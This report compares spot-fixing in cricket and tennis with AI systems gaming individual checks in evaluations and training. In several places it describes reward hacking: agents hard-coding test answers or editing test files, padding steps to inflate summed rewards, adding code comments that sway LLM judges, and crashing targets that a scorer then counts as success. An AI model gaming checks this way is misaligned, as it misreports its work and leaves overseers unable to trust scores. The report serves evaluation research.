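# Spot-fixing in Sport and the Gaming of Small Checks in AI Evaluations

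## What spot-fixing is, and what counts as a small check in an AI evaluation

Spot-fixing means secretly arranging one small event in a sporting contest, usually so that somebody can win a bet on it, without fixing the final result. Match-fixing, the more familiar offence, means arranging who wins. A spot-fixed event might be a no-ball in cricket (an illegal delivery that gives the batting side a run), a deliberately lost game in tennis or a baseball pitch thrown outside the strike zone. The most famous instance is probably the no-balls that two Pakistan bowlers delivered by prior arrangement at Lord's, in London, in 2010.

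AI developers have a similar problem. They score and train AI systems on many small automatic checks, and a system sometimes passes a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. We need to define what counts as a small event, and as a corrupt one, in each field before we can judge whether small checks are easier to corrupt unnoticed than whole results, and whether sport's experience is a useful guide.

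### Fixing a moment and fixing a match

*Competition Manipulation*, a factsheet from the Australian government agency Sport Integrity Australia, defines match-fixing as deliberately fixing a win, loss or tie. Spot-fixing means deliberately bringing about a specific occurrence unrelated to the final result, such as a yellow card, a no-ball or a lost first half. The last example is odd, since deliberately losing the first half surely hurts a team's chances of winning, and it shows that the two kinds of fix overlap. Points shaving falls somewhere between them, with a player missing a shot on purpose so that the team still wins, but by no more than four points.

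Rulebooks often don't separate spot-fixing from match-fixing. The Council of Europe (2014), explaining its convention on the manipulation of sports competitions, extends match-fixing to any intentional and improper alteration of a competition's "course or result". In cricket, Article 2 of the International Cricket Council (ICC) anti-corruption code, which lists the offences, has one clause against contriving "the result, progress, conduct or any other aspect" of an international match and another against ensuring a particular incident for betting. Under the code, whether the fix changed the result is irrelevant to a player's guilt. This broad approach is sensible for a rulebook, but this report needs to compare small events with whole results, so it uses match-fixing only to mean arranging a final result. A *sub-outcome* is one small recorded event or score inside a larger contest or evaluation.

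Most spot-fixing exists because people can bet on parts of a contest as well as on who wins. A bet on a player's performance or on a single event is called a proposition bet, or *prop bet*. The bookmaker offers odds, and the official record determines who collects. Fixing a prop bet requires someone who can make the event happen.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, describes one such pitch. Prosecutors allege that on June 15, 2025, Ortiz agreed to open the second inning against the Seattle Mariners with a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter lets go by) in exchange for about $5,000. Clase was to receive about the same for setting it up. According to the indictment, two bettors staked roughly $13,000 on that pitch shortly before the game, Ortiz threw it low and to the left of home plate,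 and the bets paid out about $26,000. The next day, an associate of Clase allegedly told one of the bettors to send about $10,000, split into smaller transfers, to several people in the Dominican Republic. If the payout included the returned stakes, as payouts normally do, the bettors cleared only about $3,000 on the pitch after the bribes.

In that account Ortiz is the player, Clase is the go-between, and the bookmaker is the party that loses money. The scorer who records what happened also matters. In professional tennis, the chair umpire enters each point into a handheld device that feeds the betting markets directly. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) brought a case against the Lithuanian umpire Edvinas Grigaitis, and a hearing officer held him liable for manipulating those entries (ITIA, *Ruling on Liability and Sanction*). ITIA's *Decision on Liability and Sanction* (2022),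 on three Tunisian umpires, describes the method, in which the umpire calls the true score aloud but enters the score that the bettors need.

A prop bet settles on the recorded outcome, so a fixer can tamper with either the event or the record of it. AI evaluations can be gamed in the same two ways. The *grader* is whoever or whatever records a sub-outcome, such as an umpire, a program that runs tests or a language model acting as judge.

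### One bug, three kinds of check

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write text and code. A model that can also run commands and edit files on its own is called an agent. In an evaluation, developers score a system to judge how capable it is. They also use scores in reinforcement learning, where the system attempts tasks repeatedly and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both usually involve far too many attempts for people to read, so the scores come from *checks*. A check is any single pass-or-fail or scored item.

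Suppose a software library has a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and a user complains that it fails on lists with an even number of entries. (The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, halfway between the middle two.) An agent receives the complaint and the code and tries to fix the function. Three kinds of check could apply to its work.

| Check | What the grader examines | Grader | Example for the median bug | A way of gaming it |
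|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | What the finished code does on one input | A program that compares two outputs | Run the function on 1, 2, 3, 4; the answer should be 2.5 | Code that recognises this exact list and returns 2.5 |
| Step reward | One step on the way to the repair | A process reward model | 0.8 for the step that traces the fault to the choice of middle entry | A diagnosis that sounds right and is wrong |
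| Rubric item | The finished change, against one written criterion | A language model acting as judge | "The change leaves other functions alone", weight 2 | A comment in the code assuring the judge that it does |

A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code on a given input and compares the output with the correct one. A *step reward* is a score for one intermediate step of a system's reasoning or action. It usually comes from a *process reward model*, a second model trained to judge steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a model's output as an estimate of whether a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. A *rubric item* is a single written criterion that the grader uses to mark an answer, and it carries a weight.

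*Gaming a check* means passing it without doing what it is meant to measure. In training, this is usually called reward hacking. The trick in the table's first row is common enough to have its own benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), in which agents can easily hard-code the answers to tests or edit the test files. One of the benchmark's detectors is a set of *held-out* checks, which the system could not see or train on. A median function with only the answer for 1, 2, 3, 4 hard-coded would fail a held-out test on 5, 6, 7, 8. The textbook warns that a system trained with step rewards may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

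Language-model judges have their own weaknesses. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) graded repairs of real software bugs with both unit tests and rubrics. They hid the agent's reasoning from the judge because earlier work had found that it can unduly sway the verdict.

### From many checks to one score

An *aggregation rule* combines the results of many checks into one score. Suppose the agent repairing the median function takes four steps, and the process reward model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, with the 0.2 for a botched edit. The attempt scores 2.6 if the rule adds the marks and 0.2 if it takes the minimum. If every step must score at least 0.5, the attempt fails.

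Now let the agent pad its work with a fifth, pointless step that earns 0.9. The sum jumps to 3.5, while the minimum stays at 0.2 and the attempt still fails the all-must-pass rule. If the agent instead dresses up the botched edit so that it earns 0.9, the sum rises only to 3.3, but the minimum climbs to 0.7, the next-weakest mark, and the attempt passes. Under a sum, any check is worth gaming. Under a minimum only the weakest is, and only until another becomes the weakest. (When every check scores either 1 or 0, the minimum and all-must-pass are the same rule. They come apart only for graded marks.)

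All three rules are in use. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for long command-line tasks whose reward is the number of tests it passes, and acknowledges that such a reward can encourage an agent to prolong its work just to pass more tests. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue for using the minimum when training on step rewards, so that the worst step determines the value of the whole answer. They found that with a sum, a model drifts toward steps that look like thinking and stops solving the problem.

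The bug repairs that Raghavendra and colleagues graded show two rules applied to the same work. Their material was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. A repair counts as a success only if it passes every hidden test, including tests that the old code already passed. Their rubrics work differently. Each item $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3, a language model marks it $s_i = 0$ or $1$, and the score is a weighted sum scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

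$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Repairs that failed the hidden tests, and so earned nothing under all-must-pass, often scored around 0.4 to 0.5 on the rubric. Many did well on the items about integrity, such as not weakening the existing tests. Rubrics are meant to give partial credit, so that a near miss scores higher than a hopeless attempt. Partial credit also means that satisfying any single item raises the score a little, which passing a single test in an all-must-pass suite does not do unless every other test passes too.

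### Corruption without intent

In both fields, a sub-outcome can be called *corrupt* when it is determined by something other than what it is meant to measure, in a way that tends to favour whoever gains from the record. The first pitch of an inning should reflect a pitcher trying to get a batter out, but if prosecutors are right, a $5,000 payment determined the one Ortiz threw. A unit test should reflect whether the code works, but a gamed test reflects a memorised answer instead. Honest mistakes, such as an umpire pressing the wrong button, don't count as corruption because they have no such tendency.

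Sports law also requires intent. The Council of Europe includes it in its definition, and a tennis umpire who pressed the wrong button by mistake has a defence. A check on an AI system can be corrupted without any intent on the system's part. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, say that cheating arises from a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it. In one set of security tasks, models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw. Some crashed the target server instead, and the automatic scorer counted that as success. This happened in at least 4.8% of the logs. NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, adds that the validity of a measurement depends on what the evaluator intended, which is a separate question from whether the model knew it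 was doing something wrong.

The history of the problem supports leaving intent out. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that simple learning algorithms found their exploits "more or less by accident", and that training then reinforced whatever had scored well. Rogero also documents newer systems that reason in writing about how to fool the grader. That reasoning affects how far to trust those systems, but a check that passes for the wrong reason is equally uninformative whether or not the system intended to fool the grader.

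### Five properties to test

The hypothesis is that small sub-outcomes are easier to corrupt without anyone noticing than whole results are, because they tend to have some or all of five properties.

1. One party controls the sub-outcome and can settle it without anyone else's help.
2. Corrupting it costs the main result little.
3. The *innocent base rate* is high, meaning that the suspicious-looking event often happens with no corruption at all.
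4. Few people watch it closely.
5. The parties know in advance exactly which event or check will count.

Major League Baseball capped bets on single pitches at $200 because, it said, they are one-off events that a single player can determine and that may not matter to the game (MLB, 2025). A decade earlier, the Council of Europe had made the broader claim that the spread of new bet types had produced bets that were easier to manipulate and manipulation that was harder to detect. Both claims are regulators' judgements, offered without a measured rate of corruption.

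Even a sub-outcome with all five properties is a tempting target only if the gain outweighs the expense or effort of corrupting it and the risk of getting caught. That risk depends on how likely an inspector is to look at the corrupted item, and how likely they are to recognise the corruption once they do. The second probability is called *detection power*.

The comparison between the two fields is an analogy, and it could fail. No one bribes an AI system in training or bets on what it does, and its only reward is the score. A more serious problem is that a fixed no-ball is incidental to the match, whereas the checks in an AI evaluation add up to the final score, so the second property may not hold for them.

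No earlier work seems to have compared spot-fixing with the gaming of AI checks. The closest is *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which draws a comparison with finance. When developers patch one exploit, new gaming appears somewhere they were not monitoring, much as financial firms shift their business to wherever regulations do not reach. The comparison covers where gaming moves after a crackdown, but does not cover whether small items are more vulnerable to begin with.

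## Cricket: three no-balls at Lord's in 2010

The Lord's case is a good first example of the five properties because courts and tribunals examined it ball by ball. Cricketers bowl in overs, sets of six deliveries by one bowler. The umpire should call a no-ball if no part of the bowler's front foot lands behind a painted line called the popping crease. The batting side then gets one run, the bowler has to bowl an extra ball, and the fielding side has fewer ways of getting the batter out on that delivery. In a Test match, a five-day international game, the two teams often score a thousand runs between them, so one extra run makes almost no difference.

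### The sting

Pakistan toured England in the summer of 2010. Mazhar Majeed, who lived in England, was the agent of Pakistan's captain, Salman Butt, and the fast bowler Mohammad Asif. Mazher Mahmood, an undercover reporter for the tabloid *News of the World*, posed as a businessman backed by a betting syndicate and recorded his dealings with Majeed. The appeal rulings in *Amir & Anor, R v* (Court of Appeal, 2011) and *Salman Butt v. International Cricket Council (ICC)* (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2013) give the fullest chronology.

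On August 18, during a Test at the Oval, another London ground, Mahmood asked Majeed to prove that he controlled players. The price was £10,000 for two no-balls. Mahmood paid it the next evening, but the players never bowled them. On the morning they were due, Majeed explained that the Pakistan coach had just spent half an hour talking to the fast bowlers about the extras (mostly penalty runs) they had given away in the previous game. The fix depended on no-balls looking ordinary, and Majeed thought two straight after that talk would look too suspicious.

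Majeed instead offered a maiden over, in which the batting side scores no runs. Butt was to bat one out in the first full over he faced and tap the middle of the pitch as a signal, but he did neither. The Court of Appeal did not believe that Butt had repented. The judges reasoned that no batter can guarantee a maiden against a hard new ball, and Majeed himself explained that the ball might have caught the edge of the bat and gone for runs.

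By now Majeed was calling ten thousand pounds "peanuts". On August 25, the night before the Lord's Test, Mahmood gave him another £140,000 in cash, which brought the total to £150,000. The Court of Arbitration for Sport describes this second payment as a deposit on future fixes. The next day's no-balls were the demonstration. Majeed named three:

- Mohammad Amir, an 18-year-old fast bowler, would overstep on the first ball of the third over.
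- Asif would overstep on the sixth ball of the tenth over.
- Amir would overstep again on the last ball of his first over to a right-handed batter.

A bowler can overstep at will, but the captain decides who bowls which over. Majeed said the plan was safe because Butt, the captain, was involved. Butt chose Amir and Asif to open the bowling, and the first two no-balls came on the named deliveries. Rain then stopped play before the third. According to the prosecution's closing speech, as reported in NDTV Sports' *Spot-fixing case* (2011), Majeed told Mahmood at 22.11 that night that the third no-ball would now come on the third ball of Amir's third full over the next day. Amir bowled a no-ball on that delivery.

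Police searched the team hotel on August 28, and the newspaper published its story the next day. Officers found £2,500 of Mahmood's marked notes in Butt's room and £1,500 in Amir's, but Asif had none. Butt and Amir said the money was a fee for opening an ice-cream parlour in Tooting.

There is no sign that anyone won a bet on these no-balls. Harris (2011), in *Pakistan cricket trio face ‘spot-fix’ criminal charges*, pointed out that no legal bookmaker takes bets on a particular no-ball in a particular over, and that nobody had shown that any bookmaker lost money. This made no difference in law, because the Court of Appeal held in *Majeed v R* (2012) that the offence of cheating at gambling "was complete before any bet was placed". The case shows that players could deliver a small event to order, but without a known winning bet it is much weaker evidence that a bettor could have made real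 money from it.

### The charges, the bans and the prison sentences

An independent tribunal under the ICC's anti-corruption code heard the case in January 2011 and announced its decisions on February 5. Article 2.1.1 of the code prohibits fixing any aspect of a match, and Article 2.4.2 imposes a duty to report a corrupt approach.

| Match | Player | Charge | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oval | Butt | Agreeing to fix two no-balls (2.1.1) | Dismissed |
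| Oval | Butt | Agreeing to bat out a maiden over (2.1.1) | Dismissed |
| Oval | Butt | Failing to report Majeed's approach about the maiden (2.4.2) | Proved |
| Lord's | Butt | Being party to the three no-balls (2.1.1) | Proved |
| Lord's | Asif | Agreeing to bowl, and bowling, one deliberate no-ball (2.1.1) | Proved |
| Lord's | Amir | Agreeing to bowl, and bowling, two deliberate no-balls (2.1.1) | Proved |

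The tribunal dismissed the maiden-over charge even though Butt had answered "Theek hai", roughly "OK", when Majeed asked him on the phone to do it. It had upheld the main charge over Lord's, so it saw no need to rule on the separate clause about bets.

The Express Tribune's *Asif blamed Salman for spot-fixing fix* (2011) reports that the three players gave conflicting accounts at the hearing. Asif said he was the "unwitting instrument" of Butt, the captain. Butt accepted that there had been a fix but denied any part in it, and Amir said he knew of none. It also reports that the tribunal could not be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the cash in the hotel rooms came from the fix. The tribunal based its case against Butt on his earlier conversations with Majeed, the timing of their contacts around Lord's, and the captain's unique ability to guarantee who would be bowling.

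The tribunal banned Butt for ten years with five suspended, Asif for seven years with two suspended, and Amir for five years with none suspended (ICC, 2011). The Court of Appeal later described two of Amir's five years as suspended, which doesn't match the tribunal's statement. All three bans ran from September 2, 2010, when the players' provisional suspensions began.

In the criminal case that followed at Southwark Crown Court in London, prosecutors charged Butt, Asif and Amir with conspiring to cheat and conspiring to accept corrupt payments, and Majeed with conspiring to cheat and conspiring to make those payments. Amir and Majeed pleaded guilty to both charges, and a jury convicted Butt and Asif. On November 3, 2011, Mr Justice Cooke sentenced Majeed to two years and eight months in prison, Butt to two years and six months, Asif to one year, and Amir to six months in a young offender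 institution.

How much the players earned is less clear. Majeed told police that £65,000 went to Asif, £10,000 to Butt and £2,500 to Amir, but lawyers for Butt and Asif rejected the figures. Asif's larger share was meant to keep him out of a rival group of fixers within the team, according to The National's *Pakistan cricketers and agent off to prison for spot-fixing*. If Majeed's figure for Amir is correct, Amir received £1,250 for each of his two deliberate no-balls.

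No appeal succeeded. The Court of Appeal upheld Amir's and Butt's sentences in November 2011 and Majeed's conviction in May 2012. Amir withdrew his challenge to the ban. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals against sports bodies, dismissed Butt's and Asif's appeals in April 2013. By then Butt was contesting only the length of his ban, partly on the ground that the three no-balls had little or no effect on the match. The tribunal had already accepted this, finding that they "had no influence whatever on the game". The Court of Arbitration for Sport gave the point little weight and thought that five effective years could reasonably be called lenient for a captain who had organised the fix.

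### Where 1.5 million to one comes from

At the trial, two statisticians estimated the odds against Majeed's predictions. David Kendix, who compiled the ICC's world rankings and was the official scorer at Lord's that week, studied when Amir and Asif had bowled no-balls in the past. He concluded that someone with only public knowledge had one chance in 1.5 million of naming the three balls correctly (Sydenham, 2011, *Second expert says no-balls had huge odds*). Benedict Bermange, a statistician for the broadcaster Sky Sports, gave the same figure for these two bowlers and one in a million for bowlers in general (Sydenham, 2011, *Huge odds of exact no-balls*).

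Neither report sets out the working, but the figure is what three independent events of about 1 in 114 each would give:

$$\left(\frac{1}{114}\right)^3 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}480{,}000}$$

This report has no Test-wide figure for 2010 to compare with the rate of 1 in 114, and rates from other matches vary widely. *On-field umpires will not be responsible for calling front-foot no-balls* reports that officials called 13 no-balls in 4,717 deliveries, or 1 in 363, in later trials in India and the West Indies, where technology checked the bowler's front foot. ESPNcricinfo's *Records for Test Matches* lists a 1977 match between West Indies and Pakistan with 103 no-balls in 395 overs, or roughly 1 in 24 deliveries. Frank Duckworth, another cricket statistician, estimated odds of 512,000 to one for the Lord's sequence, which is exactly 80 cubed and so consistent with a rate of 1 in 80. Because the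 calculation cubes the rate, the odds are very sensitive to which rate is used.

| Chance of a no-ball on any one delivery | Basis | Odds against naming three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 363 | Later camera trials | About 48 million to one |
| 1 in 114 | Implied by Kendix's figure | About 1.5 million to one |
| 1 in 80 | Implied by Duckworth's figure | 512,000 to one |
| 1 in 24 | The 1977 record match | About 14,000 to one |

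Multiplying the three chances together also assumes that no-balls are independent, which is doubtful because bowlers lose their run-up and overstep in clusters. In a 2021 Test, the Australian broadcaster Channel Seven showed the England bowler Ben Stokes overstepping on four deliveries in a row, and 14 times in all. Clustering probably matters little at Lord's, since Majeed named the first two balls the night before the match, for two different bowlers, and the third fell on another day. It would be a bigger problem if he had made hundreds of predictions and advertised only the correct ones. He did have one clear miss, the maiden over at the Oval, but a single miss barely changes the odds.

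The figure of 1.5 million to one is the odds against three correct predictions if Majeed had no inside information, not the odds against the players' innocence. To judge whether Majeed had inside information, we also need to know roughly how often people who offer such tips do. If only one in a thousand does, then after three correct predictions the odds are still about 1,500 to 1 in favour of Majeed having had it. We can't work out from this calculation which players supplied the information, which is why the tribunal needed its other evidence against Butt.

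Without the prediction, the no-balls would be very weak evidence of fixing. At a rate of one no-ball per 114 deliveries, an ordinary day of 90 overs produces four or five, and at the camera-trial rate it produces one or two. Suppose that one delivery in a million is fixed, and that every fixed delivery is a no-ball. Then, at the higher rate, only about one no-ball in 8,800 is fixed, and an investigator who looked into every no-ball would almost always find an honest mistake.

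Looking more closely at the delivery itself might help, but only in some cases. Amir's two no-balls were huge. Bermange told the court that he had seen no bigger front-foot no-balls in 50 Tests, and one overstep drew a disparaging remark from a television commentator, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Just not cricket'*. The prosecution called Asif's no-ball clear, but Bermange agreed under cross-examination that Asif had overstepped by only a fraction. It was also the fastest ball of his over, and a bowler straining for pace can easily overstep by accident. It would be hard to prove from the video alone that he did it deliberately.

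Amir had a reason to overstep so far, because a fixed no-ball is useless unless the umpire calls it. Umpires miss many no-balls, and officials called only two of Stokes's 14. The Court of Appeal noted that Amir had made sure the umpire could not miss his. A fixer wants an event that the grader is certain to record and everyone else will ignore. Amir's no-balls met the first requirement better than the second.

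### Fixes that needed other people

A bowler can overstep the line without anyone's cooperation. Most other events in sport are harder to fix alone. A baseball pitcher can throw wide on purpose, for example, but the batter may still swing. Two bowlers accused of conceding runs for money had a harder job than Amir and Asif, because runs also depend on the batter.

Mervyn Westfield was a young fast bowler at Essex, an English county club, on about £20,000 a year. On September 5, 2009, in a televised one-day match against Durham, he deliberately bowled badly in his first over in exchange for £6,000. He conceded 10 runs, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Mervyn Westfield* (Morris, 2012). Accounts differ on how many he had promised. Westfield said 12, and a team-mate, Tony Palladino, at first remembered the same number, but another Essex player recalled Palladino telling him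 10. The Court of Appeal later wrote "more than 12". By most of these accounts, Westfield conceded fewer runs than he had promised but still received the full £6,000.

Morris contrasted the runs scored off an over with the no-balls at Lord's. Bowlers control whether they bowl a no-ball, but the runs depend partly on how well the batters hit and the fielders field. A bowler can deliver six poor balls and the batters may still fail to score off them.

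Westfield was caught because he told Palladino about the fix, not because anyone spotted it by watching the over. He tipped a bag of £50 notes onto his bed in front of Palladino and explained where they came from. Palladino told other players, and the story reached the club in about March 2010. Essex reported it to the England and Wales Cricket Board, and the police became involved. Westfield said that Danish Kaneria, a senior Essex player and former Pakistan international, had made the approach, and Morris accepted this. Kaneria had also approached other Essex players, who had treated it as a joke.

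Westfield pleaded guilty to accepting a corrupt payment, and the prosecution dropped a second charge of assisting another person to cheat at gambling. Morris sentenced him to four months in prison in February 2012 and confiscated the £6,000. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal against conviction that May, in a judgment that also decided Majeed's appeal. The cricket board then banned Kaneria for life and Westfield for five years, although the Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in the Butt case describes both as lifetime bans.

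The other bowler was S. Sreesanth, an India international who played for Rajasthan Royals in the Indian Premier League (IPL), a franchise tournament of short matches. Delhi Police arrested him in May 2013 after listening in on bookmakers' phone calls. They alleged that he had agreed to give away at least 14 runs in one over against Kings XI Punjab and had tucked a towel into his waistband as the signal. He conceded 13 runs in that over. In July 2015 a Delhi court discharged him before trial because it found too little evidence to proceed, so no criminal court has convicted him.

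The Indian cricket board had meanwhile banned Sreesanth for life under its own rules. In March 2019 India's Supreme Court upheld the board's finding of guilt but set aside the life ban and told the board to reconsider the punishment. The board's ombudsman reduced the ban to seven years, and it ended in September 2020.

Sreesanth's over shows how hard it is to tell from the play alone whether an over was fixed. On the last ball he pulled his hand away from a drive hit straight back at him. An article on the website Cricket Country suggested this might have been "palpably deliberate" but conceded that the impression might be hindsight. It argued that when the fixing lasts only one over, the bowler can always claim bad luck or a loss of control.

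All three of the named no-balls at Lord's happened. Butt's maiden over did not, Westfield probably missed his target by at least two runs, and Sreesanth, if the police were right, missed his by one. The sample is tiny, but it fits the idea that an event is easier to fix when one person controls it. Control seems not to have affected how investigators found out. They relied on a reporter's hidden recordings, a team-mate's gossip and a police phone tap, and suspicion did not begin with somebody watching the cricket in any of the three cases.

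## Tennis: lost games, lost sets and umpires who entered false scores

A no-ball does a cricket team little harm because one run is such a small part of the score. Tennis is scored in points, games and sets, and at most of these levels a player can give something away with equally little harm. A player needs at least four points and a lead of two to win a game, and at least six games and a lead of two to win a set. A tie-break usually settles the set at six games all. In most professional matches, the first player to win two sets wins the match. The margin in a game or set doesn't matter once it is over, so a player can lose the first set 6–0, win the next two 6–4, and take the match with 12 games to the opponent's 14.

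Bookmakers take bets on single points, games and sets as well as matches, so a player can take money to lose a point, game or set and still try to win the match.

### What a sold game costs the seller

Selling a set lowers a player's chance of winning the match much more than selling a game does. Let $s$ be the chance that a player wins any one set. In a best-of-three match, the player's chance of winning is $s^2(3-2s)$ if they try throughout, but only $s^2$ if they give a set away, because they must then win both of the others.

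Suppose a strong player wins 80% of games when serving, 40% when the opponent serves, and 65% of tie-breaks. If games are independent, $s$ is about 0.79.

| What the player loses on purpose | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| One service game in the first set | 83% |
| Two service games in the first set | 75% |
| The whole first set | 62% |

A player can also easily lose a service game without the opponent's help. A server who misses both serves (a double fault) loses the point, and four double faults can lose a game. In that respect, losing a service game is like bowling a no-ball, as Amir did. An exact set score is closer to a promised number of runs, because a player who has agreed to lose 6–2 still has to win two games.

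Players also lose many games without fixing them. Even the strong player in the example loses one service game in five while trying to win, and a player who wins a match 6–4, 6–4 has lost eight of its 20 games.

### The 2018 review

In January 2016, BuzzFeed News and the BBC reported widespread match-fixing in tennis. In response, the sport's governing bodies appointed a panel of three lawyers. *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis* (Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin, 2018) concluded that corruption was worst in the lower tiers of professional tennis, especially in the men's game.

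The panel interviewed about 115 players and ran an anonymous online survey in 2017 that received more than 3,200 responses. The panel asked players in the survey what they knew first-hand about betting, match-fixing and the sharing of inside information. Because players chose whether to answer, the survey could not measure how many matches were fixed. The panel used it alongside betting alerts, past cases and investigators' accounts.

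Low earnings explain much of the problem. About 14,000 players were nominally professional, but only the top 250 to 350 earned enough to break even. Lewis and colleagues thought players might be especially tempted to cheat when they expected to win the match even while "contriving to lose games, sets, or points along the way". They also noted that a fix requires only one player and that many low-level matches have no spectators.

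Players already lost on purpose for reasons unconnected with betting, a practice known as tanking. A player might be injured but want to avoid a penalty for withdrawing, or might want to leave for a better-paid event. Tanking did little harm to a player's ranking, because the system counted only a man's best 18 tournaments in a year and a woman's best 16. The anti-corruption rules did not cover tanking without a betting motive, and the governing bodies rarely punished it under their other rules. An investigator who could prove that a player had stopped trying would still need evidence that somebody had paid for it.

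The panel's most contested proposal concerned live scoring data. The International Tennis Federation (ITF), which runs the lowest professional tier, had sold its scores to the data company Sportradar since 2012, and this let bookmakers offer bets during untelevised matches. Betting was available on 40,000 of the lowest-tier matches in 2013 and on more than 60,000 in 2016. The Tennis Integrity Unit, then the sport's investigating body, received 15 alerts about that tier in 2013 and 240 in 2016. The number of matches grew by only about half, so the extra matches alone can't explain the sixteenfold rise in alerts. Some of the rise could reflect more vigilant reporting.

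Lewis and colleagues recommended ending the supply of official live data for the events with the least prize money, $15,000. In 2021 the ITF instead extended its Sportradar deal for three years, according to *The maestro*, a 2023 Washington Post investigation. The ITF argued that unofficial data would be riskier because it could reach unlicensed bookmakers outside anyone's control. The objection is reasonable, but the panel had anticipated it and wanted investigators to monitor and disrupt betting on unofficial scores. Bookmakers have evidently kept taking bets on this tier, since men's $15,000 events still produced 16 alerts in 2025.

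### Grigor Sargsyan's price list

The best evidence of how players sold parts of matches comes from the network of Grigor Sargsyan, who was a law student in Brussels when he began fixing in 2014. He took about $350, most of his savings, to a small tournament in Arlon, Belgium, and offered a player a share of his winnings to lose the second set 6–0. The bet paid 11 to 1. Sargsyan told The Washington Post that he came away with nearly $4,000 and gave the player about $600.

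By June 2018 he was quoting prices by the game. Before a tournament in Thailand, he messaged one player offering €1,000 for losing her first service game and €1,200 for losing her second, though she could still win the match. Together the two payments roughly equalled the winner's prize at some of the smallest tournaments, which was as low as $2,352. For the strong player in the table above, the same deal would cut the chance of winning from 89% to 75%, so the payments would easily exceed the expected loss of prize money.

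Whole sets usually cost more:

- Karim Hossam, an Egyptian player, described an offer of $2,500 to lose a set.
- His brother Youssef could earn $4,000 for the two of them by losing a first set 6–2 to a much weaker opponent.
- Dagmara Baskova, a Slovak player, said she received $10,000 for a fix and about $50,000 in all.

Karim Hossam explained that higher-ranked players got better offers because bettors expected them to win. A surprising loss pays more but is harder to produce. Youssef had to hit forehands two metres out and serve double faults to avoid winning too many games. Sargsyan complained when players made their losses obvious.

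The network involved more than 180 players from over 30 countries (Rascoe, 2023). One recruiter, the Chilean coach Sebastian Rivera, brought in 34 of them and received at least $90,000 in commission. Rivera told the *Post* that he had been working undercover for a BBC journalist, but the BBC said it had seen no evidence of this.

Sargsyan's associates split their stakes into many small bets and had recruits place them. An official quoted in AP's *Investigators unravel suspected ringleader of tennis match-fixing ring* put the risk of detection from bets that small at "almost zero", so the police needed other evidence.

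In June 2018 investigators raided Sargsyan's parents' house in Brussels and seized four phones. Sargsyan had used his phone to search for "match fixing tennis hossam", apparently a reference to the Egyptian brothers, according to an extract from *The Washington Post*'s reporting that was published on Slashdot. The phones held thousands of messages, betting receipts and bank transfers. Other receipts showed that Andranik Martirosyan, a man in Armenia, sent money to players and their relatives through MoneyGram. Accounts linked to Martirosyan received at least €9 million in two years. *Post* reporters later compared fixes agreed in the messages with point-by-point scores, which on their own would have shown only that a player had lost a game.

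A Belgian court sentenced Sargsyan to five years in prison in 2023. The Brussels Times' *Seven Belgian tennis players suspended for up to 4 years for match-fixing* reports that the group had rigged at least 375 matches, that six other members received prison sentences of up to three years, and that the court confiscated more than €10 million. Martirosyan received three years and lost an appeal, according to *Belgian Court Rejects Appeal Filed by West Armenia Football Club Insider*.

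The criminal court also convicted seven Belgian players, who then agreed suspensions with the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), the successor to the Tennis Integrity Unit. ITIA (2023) names the players. Cases based on the investigation continued for years. In 2025 the ITIA banned the French player Thomas Setodji for ten years in connection with the criminal case, and it later confirmed that the Court of Arbitration for Sport had dismissed his appeal.

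### When the play is honest and the score is false

A corrupt umpire can enter a false score on the handheld device without influencing play, much as a faulty judge model can give the wrong mark to an AI system's honest work. The players know the true score, so the umpire normally has to call it aloud while entering a false one. In the Belardi case, the ITIA alleged that an umpire was told to do this in at least six matches so that the audio recording would contain the correct score.

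The 2022 decision on three Tunisian umpires shows how false scores were entered. In a match in October 2020, Majd Affi was umpiring a game in which one player won the first four points. Affi called the game for that player, but entered a different score on the device that sent scores to the betting markets.

| Point | Affi's call | Affi's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40–0 | 40–0 |
| 4 | Game | 40–15 |
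| 5 | None, the game was over | 40–30 |
| 6 | None | 40–40 |
| 7 | None | Advantage |
| 8 | None | Game |

ITIA blacked out several of these scores before publication, but the rules of tennis leave only one way to fill them in. Two accounts had bet on the score that the invented points produced, and won. In a similar game from another match, Affi recorded the right winner but too many points. The set score therefore stayed correct, and anyone checking only the final result would have found nothing wrong.

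Bookmakers stopped offering bets on Affi's matches in March 2020 because they suspected manipulation. He got around this by selecting another umpire's name on the device in nine matches that autumn. The bettors targeted the fifth game of the first set in match after match, so everyone involved knew in advance which game would count.

The hearing officer, Jane Mulcahy, needed to find only that corruption was more likely than not. Investigators found no payments to the umpires and relied on betting reports, comparisons between the audio and the entries, and the timing of points. In one game, three invented points lasted one second each. Abderahim Gharsallah, another of the umpires, said he had made honest mistakes over a career of 1,500 matches. When asked how he had made the same error twice in one match, he replied, "I can make the same mistake many times." He had no sensible explanation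 for never pressing the undo button.

ITIA brought 20 match-related charges against Affi and Gharsallah, and the audio was decisive. Mulcahy upheld 16 of them at least in part, and all 16 involved a mismatch between the audio and the recorded score. Of the four that failed, three dated from 2016 and 2017, before the devices recorded sound. In the fourth, the call matched the entry.

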